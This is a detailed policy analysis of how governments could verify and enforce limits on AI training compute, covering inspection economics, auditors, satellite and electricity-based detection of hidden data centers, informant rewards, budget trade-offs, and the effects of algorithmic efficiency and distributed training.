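The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors and a safeguards budget of roughly €150 million a year. The inspectors make about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year to more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other sites. That is about €50,000 per visit, including the cost of laboratories and headquarters staff.

Inspecting chips might be much cheaper. Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that about 70 random inspections a month for every million exported chips would give a 95 percent chance of noticing any given chip's diversion within six months. Those 840 visits a year would cost about $2.5 million, or roughly $3,000 each. That seems low for a trained inspector who has to fly somewhere, but even at the IAEA's average cost, the visits would total about €42 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the price of a million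 chips at $30,000 each.

The estimate depends on inspectors visiting large sites more often, which protects most chips but not every site. If visits were strictly proportional to the number of chips, inspectors would visit a site with 10,000 chips about every six weeks and a site with 1,000 every 14 months. The smaller site would have about a one-in-three chance of a visit within six months. A smuggler would rather set up ten small front companies than one large one, so small new buyers need more visits than a proportional schedule would give them.

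The IAEA also has some advantages that chip inspectors would lack. Ansari lists the agency's methods as accounting for declared material, inspections, remote cameras, environmental sampling and satellite images. Environmental sampling works because enriching uranium leaves tiny particles on walls and equipment that a laboratory can identify years later. A training run leaves no such trace on a chip, so an inspector who arrives later cannot reconstruct what the chip did unless someone kept a trustworthy record while it was working.

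### The inspection game

An authority that decides each time whether a visit is worthwhile will visit less when it expects developers to comply, and developers know this. Economists use the inspection game to work out the result. In the standard version, given in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), a developer chooses whether to violate a rule while an inspector chooses whether to visit, and neither knows the other's choice.

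A developer that gains b from an undetected violation and pays a fine F if caught has a deterrence threshold of b/(b + F). Here the detection probability is sv, where v is the chance that the inspector visits and s is the chance that a visit finds the violation. It equals the threshold when

v = b / (s(b + F))

With a gain of 1, a fine of 5 and s at 0.8, v is 0.21. The developer complies if the inspector visits more often than that and violates if the visits are less frequent.

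Now take the inspector's side. Each visit costs c, and catching a violation is worth D to the inspector. If a share w of developers violate, a visit is worth wsD on average, so the inspector is indifferent between visiting and staying home when

w = c / (sD)

Suppose a visit costs $1 million and catching a violation is worth $25 million to the inspector. Then w, the violation rate at which visits break even, is 5 percent. If more than 5 percent of developers violated, the inspector would visit every developer, and violating would no longer be worthwhile. If fewer did, the inspector would make no visits, and violations would rise. The only stable outcome is for the inspector to visit 21 percent of the time and developers to violate 5 percent of the time.

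The fine does not appear in the formula for w. If the government doubles the fine to 10, v falls from 0.21 to 0.11, but the violation rate stays at 5 percent. The political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out this "paradox of penalties". A heavier fine deters developers, so inspectors visit less often, until developers are as willing to violate as before. The government saves money on visits but does not reduce violations. To do that, it has to make visits cheaper or make catches worth more to the inspectors. Halving the cost of a visit would cut the violation rate to 2.5 percent.

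The paradox disappears if the inspector keeps the fine, as in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' own version of the game. A heavier fine then makes catching a violator more valuable to the inspector, and violations fall. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar game in which one AI program answers questions and another audits it. The auditor does not receive the fine, and how often the first program behaves well depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs.

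The paradox matters less for catastrophic training than for traffic offenses, because a government should value catching a dangerous run very highly. If a catch were worth $10 billion to the inspector, the violation rate would be about one in 8,000. But the people who decide on visits may not value a catch that highly. An inspection office pays for visits out of its own budget, upsets companies and foreign governments, and gets little credit for years when it finds nothing.

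### Committing to visits in advance

The authority can avoid this paradox by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If it binds itself to visit with a probability slightly above 0.21, regardless of what it expects to find, the developer does better by complying. A heavier fine then does help, because the authority can deter violations with fewer visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) calls this "inspector leadership" and describes the commitment as a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. The authority must keep visiting even though it almost never finds anything, so a legislature may be tempted to cut the visits to save money. A law or treaty that fixes the rate and funds the visits in advance would make the commitment more credible.

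Committing to a fixed number of visits works less well, because the developer in von Stengel's model knows how many remain and obeys the rules only until they run out. Suppose an authority has one inspection to use in three periods, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain. Its best strategy is to visit with probability one quarter in each of the first two periods and one half in the third. Half the time, the visit therefore comes before the last period, and the developer can violate safely afterward. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency and use a public randomizing device to decide when visits happen, so that the developer would never know it had seen the last one.

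### Random and scheduled visits

The pending Chip Security Act lists "periodic" on-site audits as one way of checking exported chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not require random visits, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors make random or short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones.

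A simple example supports the objection. Suppose a forbidden run takes 60 days and inspectors come every 90 days on a known schedule. A developer that starts the day after a visit can finish before the next one. If the same number of visits came at random times, the chance of at least one during the run would be 49 percent. In the invented cases, that is above the solvent firm's threshold of 17 percent but below the state program's 83 percent. Deterring the state program would take a random visit every 34 days on average, even if every visit found the violation and the state kept nothing from a run that inspectors stopped.

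Advance notice undermines checks on how chips are being used more than it undermines chip counts. Five thousand H100s fill about 625 servers weighing around 80 tons, so an owner who has moved them elsewhere cannot easily bring them back for a scheduled count. But an operator can stop a training run in minutes. Scheduled visits are therefore good enough for counting chips, servicing cameras and replacing seals, while checks on how the chips are being used should be unannounced or rely on instruments that record continuously. The commerce secretary could write unannounced visits into the rules under the act, since the word "periodic" does not exclude them.

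BIS inspectors usually cannot make surprise visits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports that might reach Russia and Belarus, describes the usual process. BIS specialists notify the foreign government, the company or both before a check, and officers then arrange a date with the embassy and the local authorities. Of 676 such checks in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, 544 ended favorably. Officers found signs of a violation in 38 and could not complete the other 94. If some owners used the warning to hide violations, the true number is higher than 38.

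### Government inspectors and treaty bodies

A government can inspect data centers at home much as it inspects factories, with a warrant and police support. Abroad, it needs the host country's consent. When Grunewald wrote, BIS had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The inspector general found that the specialists who choose which buyers to visit used different methods, searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and made no risk assessments. BIS could fix these problems fairly cheaply, but its officers would still need China's consent to inspect a data center in Shenzhen.

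An agreement between rivals needs inspectors that both sides accept. The usual model is the IAEA, which checks compliance but does not punish anyone. It reports apparent violations to its member states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues note that the nuclear system also treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

The United States and China are the countries that such an agreement would most need to bind, and both can veto Security Council resolutions. If an AI inspectorate modeled on the IAEA proved that one of them had cheated, that country could veto enforcement. Inspections would still be useful because the other country would know early enough to respond. But the inspectorate would make cheating more likely to be detected while leaving the penalty to the states, whose threats are often hard to believe.

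### Private auditors

Grunewald proposes that private companies do routine checks on exported chips. Importers would have to hire an auditing firm accredited by BIS, such as a big accounting or product-testing company. The firm would make random visits under a plan approved by BIS and report signs of diversion. BIS could penalize auditors that did not carry out their approved plans. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the program and six to 14 people to run it. The number of auditors would grow with the chip trade without Congress having to raise BIS's budget. Avellar points out that no such accreditation system exists yet.

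The plan's weakness is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports its customers will probably lose them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher.

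The researchers then changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random sample of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the plants responded by polluting less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most.

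BIS could adopt the same rules for chips. It could charge importers a fee, put the money in a fund, assign auditors by lottery and send its own officers to repeat some visits. If an auditor falsified 5 percent of its reports, repeating 59 randomly chosen visits would expose at least one false report with 95 percent probability. BIS's small staff abroad would be better used this way than in trying to visit every buyer. Chip audits may also be easier to police than pollution audits, because a missing server will still be missing at the second inspection, while emissions change from day to day.

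Government inspectors can be corrupt too. Official rules at Madagascar's main port assigned customs declarations to inspectors at random, but Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2020), in *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs*, found that insiders had manipulated the assignments. The declarations they steered were more at risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. When a third party took over the assignments, a new kind of manipulation appeared. Outsiders therefore need to be able to check any lottery that assigns inspectors to data centers.

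### Protecting secrets

Inspectors learn things that data center owners want to keep secret. A chip count reveals how much compute a company or an army has. Power readings can show when a developer is training and for how long. Inspectors need the code and data to rerun a training run, and the saved copies from that run contain the model itself. In a world that needs such inspections, this information would be comparable in sensitivity to the location of nuclear weapons, according to Scher and Thiergart.

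An inspected government would worry that the other side's inspectors were spies or that their instruments contained hidden transmitters, and the inspecting government would worry that its hosts had tampered with them. Baker and colleagues propose equipment that both sides examine and then guard together. A jointly guarded data center could rerun a sample of work and release only a yes or no answer, so neither side's inspectors would see the code. Building one would take new research and a lot of money, and a thief who got inside would find several developers' most valuable secrets.

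Governments can avoid part of the problem by using the least revealing check that works. For example, checking that the links between groups of chips are slow requires no access to code. An authority can also exempt small data centers, which limits how many companies must admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues, for instance, cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

Military data centers are the hardest case. In some nuclear inspections, the host may cover sensitive equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as it satisfies them in another way. A defense ministry could let inspectors count its chips and check its cables while hiding its screens. If that left too much doubt about what the chips were computing, *How to Catch a GPU* proposes switching them off and verifying that they stay off. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 20,000 H100s costs nearly $1 million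 a day, so most owners would have a good reason to let inspectors see more.

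## Finding undeclared computing power

Inspectors can check only the data centers they know about, so a violator can avoid them by training somewhere else. Suppose an authority would catch 95 percent of forbidden runs at declared sites but only 30 percent at undeclared ones. A violator who knows this will use an undeclared site, and more inspections of declared sites won't change that. A 30 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the invented solvent firm, whose deterrence threshold is 17 percent when detection stops the run. It is far too low to deter the state program (threshold 83 percent) or the shell company (91 percent).

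An undeclared site needs only a small share of the world's compute for a large training run. About 3,700 H100s can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and the world had about 21 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To rule out such a run by inspecting only declared sites, the authority would need declarations covering more than 99.98 percent of all compute.

### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

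*How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), written by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, divides enforcement into three problems: preventing violations at the sites an authority monitors, making sure that newly made chips go only to those sites, and finding chips that are already elsewhere.

They expect governments to be able to handle monitored sites and new chips. If monitoring leaves doubt about a site, the authority can cut its power. If it cannot track new chips, it can halt production at the few factories that make them. Both approaches deal with each chip individually, so they still work when a dangerous run needs fewer chips. Hidden chips get harder to find as the run shrinks, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. An authority that tracked every new chip would have to search only for chips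 sold before the agreement began.

Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would limit training compute but include no way to find hidden chips.

### Sales records

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to other owners. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the other owners include smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories.

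Most of those owners are probably easy to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million H100-equivalents would still be unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Their figure leaves out smuggled chips, which would add several hundred thousand. This limit is much too high to be reassuring, since a million H100s would be enough for 270 clusters of 3,700.

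Epoch AI worked from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. A government could get better data by demanding invoices from chip sellers, and this should cost little because a handful of companies sell nearly all AI chips. It could also ask suppliers of other specialized data-center equipment for their records, as Baker and colleagues suggest. But sales records show who owns the equipment but not where it is. Chip companies also book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers and sells them on.

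Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for data centers. They cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data-center electricity went to non-AI work, so a search for data centers would mostly find irrelevant ones.

### Satellite and aerial images

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody has tried to hide them. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, though its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with that much cooling stands out. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and one of 100 has no distinctive features from above.

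The 10-megawatt limit is based on one study of satellite images that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. His program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the study included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that the program can't find small sites, since a program that found a third of them would miss four in a row about 20 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis, that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research.

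The limit may also be too optimistic, because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one somewhere in a country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, calls ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warns that its search may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute.

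Epoch AI's map of AI data centers gives some idea of how much a determined search can find. It covered 15 percent of the world's AI chips when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote. By September 2026 it covered 44 percent, at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an estimate of 46 percent as of December 3, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The increase suggests that much of the earlier gap came from lack of effort. But roughly half of the world's AI compute is still missing from the map, even though most of its owners are probably not hiding it.

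Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $15, photographing the Malaysian state of Johor once would cost about $290,000. Photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million, more than the 2026 budget of BIS's enforcement unit. Governments with their own satellites avoid these prices, but their analysts still have to examine the images. Photographing only sites already suspected on other evidence is much cheaper.

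Photographs are most useful while a data center is under construction. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months to go from concept to opening. Images from May 2024 show construction yards on a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, five months before the developer announced a data center there, but the analysts already knew where to look.

Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but only where the government allows the flight. By April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI removed the extra turbines. No one could count on a similar flight over a secret military site in a rival state.

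### Electricity records

Data centers use electricity day and night at a nearly constant rate, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electric utility can search its records for this pattern at little cost. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would show up, but so would steel mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines and other data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An authority would therefore need the utility's cooperation to get a list of possible sites, and would then have to check them.

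The list gets longer as the authority looks for smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They also say that chips' computation per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site with chips three years newer would hold about four times as much compute, so a detection limit fixed in megawatts would miss larger training runs each year.

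### What a hidden site could train

How much these limits matter depends on the size of the training runs that an agreement forbids. The table assumes the chips operate at 35 percent of top speed. The last column gives Koopmanschap and Barten's judgment for sites that nobody has tried to hide.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
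| 100,000 | 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years | 91 years | Much harder |
| 100 | 11 months | 9 years | 91 years | 900 years | No distinctive features |

Four of the compared proposals limit total training compute, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Satellites could do a lot to enforce a limit of 10^27 but very little to enforce one of 10^24, since a single site too small for them to find would need years to exceed the higher limit.

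Deliberate hiding weakens even the higher limit. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A site at the top of that range could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 11 months.

Several small sites could also share one training run. The agreement drafted by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI) would therefore require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably find. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also limiting the total memory of an unregistered cluster. It estimates that this limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a very large model and force the violator to use five times as many sites.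 MIRI expects so many sites to be very hard to keep secret, since each would need visits from technicians.

### Underwater sites

Baker and colleagues list underwater data centers among those that would be hard to find. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) think using them to break an agreement would be much harder than using sites on land. Large training runs need constant repairs, and technicians cannot easily reach a machine on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 interruptions in 54 days.

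Satellites would probably not find an underwater computing site once it was running, and underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers of it, which usually means inside the host country's waters. Construction would be easier to spot, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables the site would need. Underwater sites therefore change the overall chance of detection very little, as long as somebody is watching those ships.

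### Informants

Every hidden data center has people who know about it, including builders, technicians and the engineers who use it. If each of them has an independent 2 percent chance of telling the authority, the chance that at least one reports is about 10 percent when five people know, 33 percent when 20 know and 87 percent when 100 know. Informants are therefore most useful against large projects. In practice their decisions are not independent, since people who work for a government that jails informants will all be more reluctant to talk.

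Informants also matter more than satellites if an agreement restricts research as well as training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that researchers used less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But he estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI systems, few enough for an authority to interview many of them. He puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects and suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

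### Rewards for reporting chip smuggling

Rewards could make people more willing to report. If rewards raised each person's chance of reporting from 2 to 5 percent, the chance that at least one of 20 people reported would rise from 33 to 64 percent.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, sponsored by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would set up a reward program at BIS. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. BIS would have to open a secure channel for tips within 120 days and start a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days. Employers could not punish employees for lawful reports.

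The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but news outlets had reported no House vote by early December. Eastland's list of chip measures in the final defense package includes neither this bill nor the Remote Access Security Act. The bill will lapse if the House does not pass it before January 3, 2027.

An informant's reward would depend on how much of the fine the United States could collect. If a solvent company paid the maximum civil fine of $200 million for illegally selling $100 million worth of chips, the informant would receive $20 million to $60 million. If the seller were a shell company with only $1 million, the informant would receive at most $300,000. An informant who exposed a foreign state's hidden data center would probably get nothing, because the United States could not collect a fine.

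A government could fix this by paying informants for each chip found instead of a share of fines. At $3,000 per chip, a tenth of the price of an H100, the reward for exposing a cluster of 3,700 chips would be about $11 million, which would have to come from public funds.

The closest American precedent is the Securities and Exchange Commission's program for reporting financial violations, which also pays 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Scher notes that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Since awards cannot exceed 30 percent, those cases must have brought in at least $6.7 billion. This shows that many insiders will report violations for money, but not how many of those violations the commission would have found anyway. BIS's program would be much smaller at first. If informants had prompted every BIS case in 2025, they would have received between $19 million and $58 million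 of the $192 million in penalties.

The rewards would cost taxpayers little, because fines would fund them. Investigating the tips would cost more, and BIS has already fallen behind on its foreign checks.

A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI law or serious dangers to the public. It was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill could help someone report a secret training run, but an employee might have trouble showing that the run was illegal because no federal law currently limits the size of training runs.

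### Combining the sources

Suppose sales records, satellite images and informants each find 30 percent of hidden sites. If they succeed or fail independently, all three miss 34 percent of sites (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so together they find 66 percent. An authority would need five such sources to find about 83 percent, the state program's threshold.

The sources will probably not be independent, because a site that one of them misses is often hard for the others to find too. Suppose half of the hidden sites belong to careless owners and half to careful ones, and each source finds 55 percent of the careless owners' sites and 5 percent of the careful owners'. Each source still finds 30 percent on average. Together, the three find 91 percent of the careless owners' sites but only 14 percent of the careful owners', or 53 percent overall. A state program would presumably be careful, so the chance of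 detection that would deter it is closer to 14 percent than to 53.

Combining sources also increases false alarms if the authority acts whenever any one of them points to a site. If it waited until two of the three pointed to the same site, it would find only 22 percent of hidden sites, assuming the sources are independent. A better approach is to check the sites flagged by one source against another. If electricity records pointed to 1,000 buildings, visiting them all would cost €50 million at the IAEA's average of €50,000 per visit. If satellite images ruled out 900 of them, visiting the remaining 100 would cost €5 million, though the authority would miss any hidden site that the images wrongly ruled out.

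Finding undeclared computing power eventually requires inspecting sites in person. MIRI's proposed agreement would let the United States and China demand inspections of suspicious sites, as well as random ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has used this right, so nobody knows whether a powerful state would let the inspectors in.

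## Dividing a limited budget among the tools

An authority that wants to stop dangerous training has to divide its budget between looking for violations and keeping chips away from likely violators. The best division depends mainly on who the likely violators are, because some will obey a rule once inspection is good enough, while others will break it at any detection rate the authority can afford.

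### A model with ten actors

Suppose ten actors each plan one dangerous training run: six solvent firms, three shell companies and one state program. Their gains and penalties come from the three invented cases. A solvent firm therefore gives up its run at a detection probability, p, of one in six (about 0.17), the state program at 0.83 and a shell company at 0.91. All the other numbers in the model are also invented.

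The authority spends a share x of its budget on inspection, which gives

p = 0.05 + 0.25x

So it hears of one run in 20 without any inspection, and finds 30 percent of runs if it spends everything on inspection. The rest of the money pays for access controls. These keep chips from a share 0.6(1 − x) of shell companies and 0.5(1 − x) of state programs, but from none of the firms, which can buy chips lawfully. An actor that is still willing and has chips completes its run unless the authority detects it. The expected number of completed runs is

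(1 − p) × [W + 3(1 − 0.6(1 − x)) + (1 − 0.5(1 − x))]

where W, the number of firms still willing, is six if p is below one in six and zero otherwise.

| Share spent on inspection | Detection probability | Runs by firms | Runs by shell companies | Runs by the state program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.46 | 0.165 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.47 | 0.168 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
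| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

If the authority spends everything on access controls, 7.3 runs finish, and firms carry out 5.7 of them. If it moves 46 percent of the budget to inspection, the total is still 7.3 because every firm still expects to profit. At 47 percent, all six firms drop out and the total falls to 2.3.

Beyond that point, extra inspection does harm, because it catches a few more shell companies but takes money from the controls that keep chips away from them. The authority should therefore inspect enough to deter the actors it can deter, and spend the rest on those controls.

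In practice the authority will not know the firms' threshold exactly, and it loses much more by inspecting too little than by inspecting too much. If it spends 60 percent on inspection, p is 0.20 and 2.5 runs finish, only 0.15 more than at the best point. If it spends 47 percent and the firms' true threshold is 0.20, about 7.3 runs finish. The extra inspection is worthwhile if there is at least a 3 percent chance that the threshold is 0.20.

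Heavier penalties also leave more money for access controls. A $10 billion penalty lowers the firms' threshold to 0.09, so the authority can deter them with 17 percent of its budget. It can then spend the other 83 percent on access controls, and only 1.9 runs finish.

### When the best mix changes

The best way to divide the budget depends on how well access controls work. If they can block at most 20 percent of shell companies and 10 percent of state programs, instead of 60 and 50 percent, the mixed budget leaves 3.0 runs and inspection alone leaves 2.8. The authority should then spend the whole budget on inspection. Inspection alone becomes the better choice when the controls are about half as effective as the model first assumed.

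Real access controls could fall above or below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought enough chips into China through 2025 for about 26 clusters of 25,000 H100s. A state program that needs one such cluster can probably get it more than half the time, so 50 percent looks optimistic for China. It may be realistic for a poorer state without a large black market.

The model also assumes that inspectors find every kind of actor equally often. Shell companies and state programs are more likely to use undeclared sites, where inspection does little. If p stays at 0.05 for them however much the authority inspects, the mixed budget leaves 2.6 runs and inspection alone leaves 3.8. Even with the weaker controls, the mixed budget leaves 3.4 runs, still fewer than inspection alone. Spending everything on inspection is therefore better only if the controls are weak and inspectors can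 find hidden data centers.

A state program's run might do many times as much harm as a firm's. The 47 percent split remains best until the state's run counts about 38 times as much as any other. Above that, the authority should ignore the firms and spend the whole budget on denial. An official who cares only about one rival's military might accept that, but one who worries that any developer could lose control of a model would not.

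Lawful users also bear a cost. Suppose access controls at full strength would cost them $10 billion, as in the earlier example of 1,000 buyers who each lose $10 million of business. The mixed budget would then cost lawful users $5.3 billion and prevent 0.49 more runs than inspection alone. The mixed budget is worth that cost only if an average run would do more than about $10.9 billion of harm.

Inspection also burdens lawful users, who have to keep records and admit inspectors. If full inspection cost them $4 billion, the break-even harm would fall to about $6.5 billion. Neither figure would change the choice for a run that might cause a trillion-dollar disaster, but either could for a run that would only help a competitor.

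### What the model leaves out

Real firms differ in what they stand to gain and lose, so their thresholds would vary, and more inspection would deter them one by one instead of all at once. The authority would stop adding inspectors when the next dollar would prevent more runs through denial than through deterrence. That point is hard to find without knowing the firms' finances.

Inspection probably has diminishing returns, because an authority visits the largest and most suspicious sites first. If p rose with the square root of x, still from 0.05 to 0.30, the authority could deter the firms by spending 22 percent of its budget on inspection, and only 1.8 runs would remain.

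Access controls and investigations also reinforce each other, because evading the controls gives investigators more to notice, and inspecting exported chips tightens the controls. On the other hand, each actor in the model tries only once, while a real shell company that fails can try again under another name.

The model also assumes that every violator whom the authority detects pays the full penalty, and that inspectors never accuse an innocent actor.

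Finally, no single official controls the whole budget. Congress funds BIS's officers, but Nvidia's shareholders and foreign buyers bear most of the cost of an export ban. A government may choose bans over inspectors because bans add little to its own spending, even when inspectors would prevent more dangerous training runs for the same total cost.

### As dangerous runs need less compute

A limit on the size of training runs weakens as developers learn to get the same results from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F, by

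C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the compute needed the year before, since exp(0.297/0.168) is about six.

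At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 5 × 10^23 in three years. But the estimate is very uncertain. It is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, and depending on the family, the improvement is anywhere from fourfold to 20-fold a year. The full range is from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The estimate also assumes that small and large runs benefit equally. *The Closing Window* collects estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year.

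The table shows how many H100s, at 35 percent of top speed, would finish the equivalent of today's 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days.

| Years from now | 3 times less compute a year | 6 times | 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37,000 | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 6,100 | 610 |
| 2 | 4,100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 170 | 1 |

Even at the slowest rate, the run shrinks from needing a site that satellites find easily to fitting in one that looks like a hospital from above. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips for 90 days costs about $160 million today. After three years of sixfold annual gains, it would cost about $730,000, which thousands of organizations could afford.

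In the ten-actor model, cheaper runs would add shell companies. With 30 shell companies instead of three, spending the whole budget on denial leaves 17.6 runs, the same as the 47 percent split. But denial also gets harder, since a buyer who needs 170 chips can collect them from a few market stalls. Inspection weakens too. If p can rise only to 0.15, no amount of inspection deters the firms, so the authority has to raise their penalty. With the $10 billion penalty, spending 41 percent of the budget on inspection deters them again and leaves 2.4 runs.

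Anthropic gave the strongest recent sign that the size of a training run is a poor guide to a model's ability. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some of the most capable anywhere. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a cofounder, credited algorithms for much of the recent improvement. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research, even if runs do not grow. He also warned that a threshold of 10^26 misses strong models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead, though it thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

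backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, calls this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such plan would let developers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that authorities watch every cluster big enough to use them. That assumption fails sooner if dangerous runs are already smaller than people thought. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10^26. The statement therefore does not show that the best model available needs less than that, but it does show that a rule set at 10^26 would miss models close to the best.

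An authority could lower its threshold every year as algorithms improve, but it would need to know how fast they are improving, and developers keep that secret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got unusual access to measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Regulators with legal powers could see more, but would have the same difficulty interpreting it.

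### Training across distant sites

Developers are also learning to train models without a single large cluster. In ordinary training, the chips combine their weight updates after every small batch of data and wait for the result before continuing. This requires very fast links, so the chips are usually in one building.

When distant sites train a model together, each site trains a full copy on its own data for hundreds of steps, then sends the others the total change in its weights. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the model and repeat. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If each step takes ten seconds, sending that much after every step needs a link of 160 gigabits per second. Sending it every 500 steps needs only about 0.3 gigabits per second, which a good business internet connection can carry.

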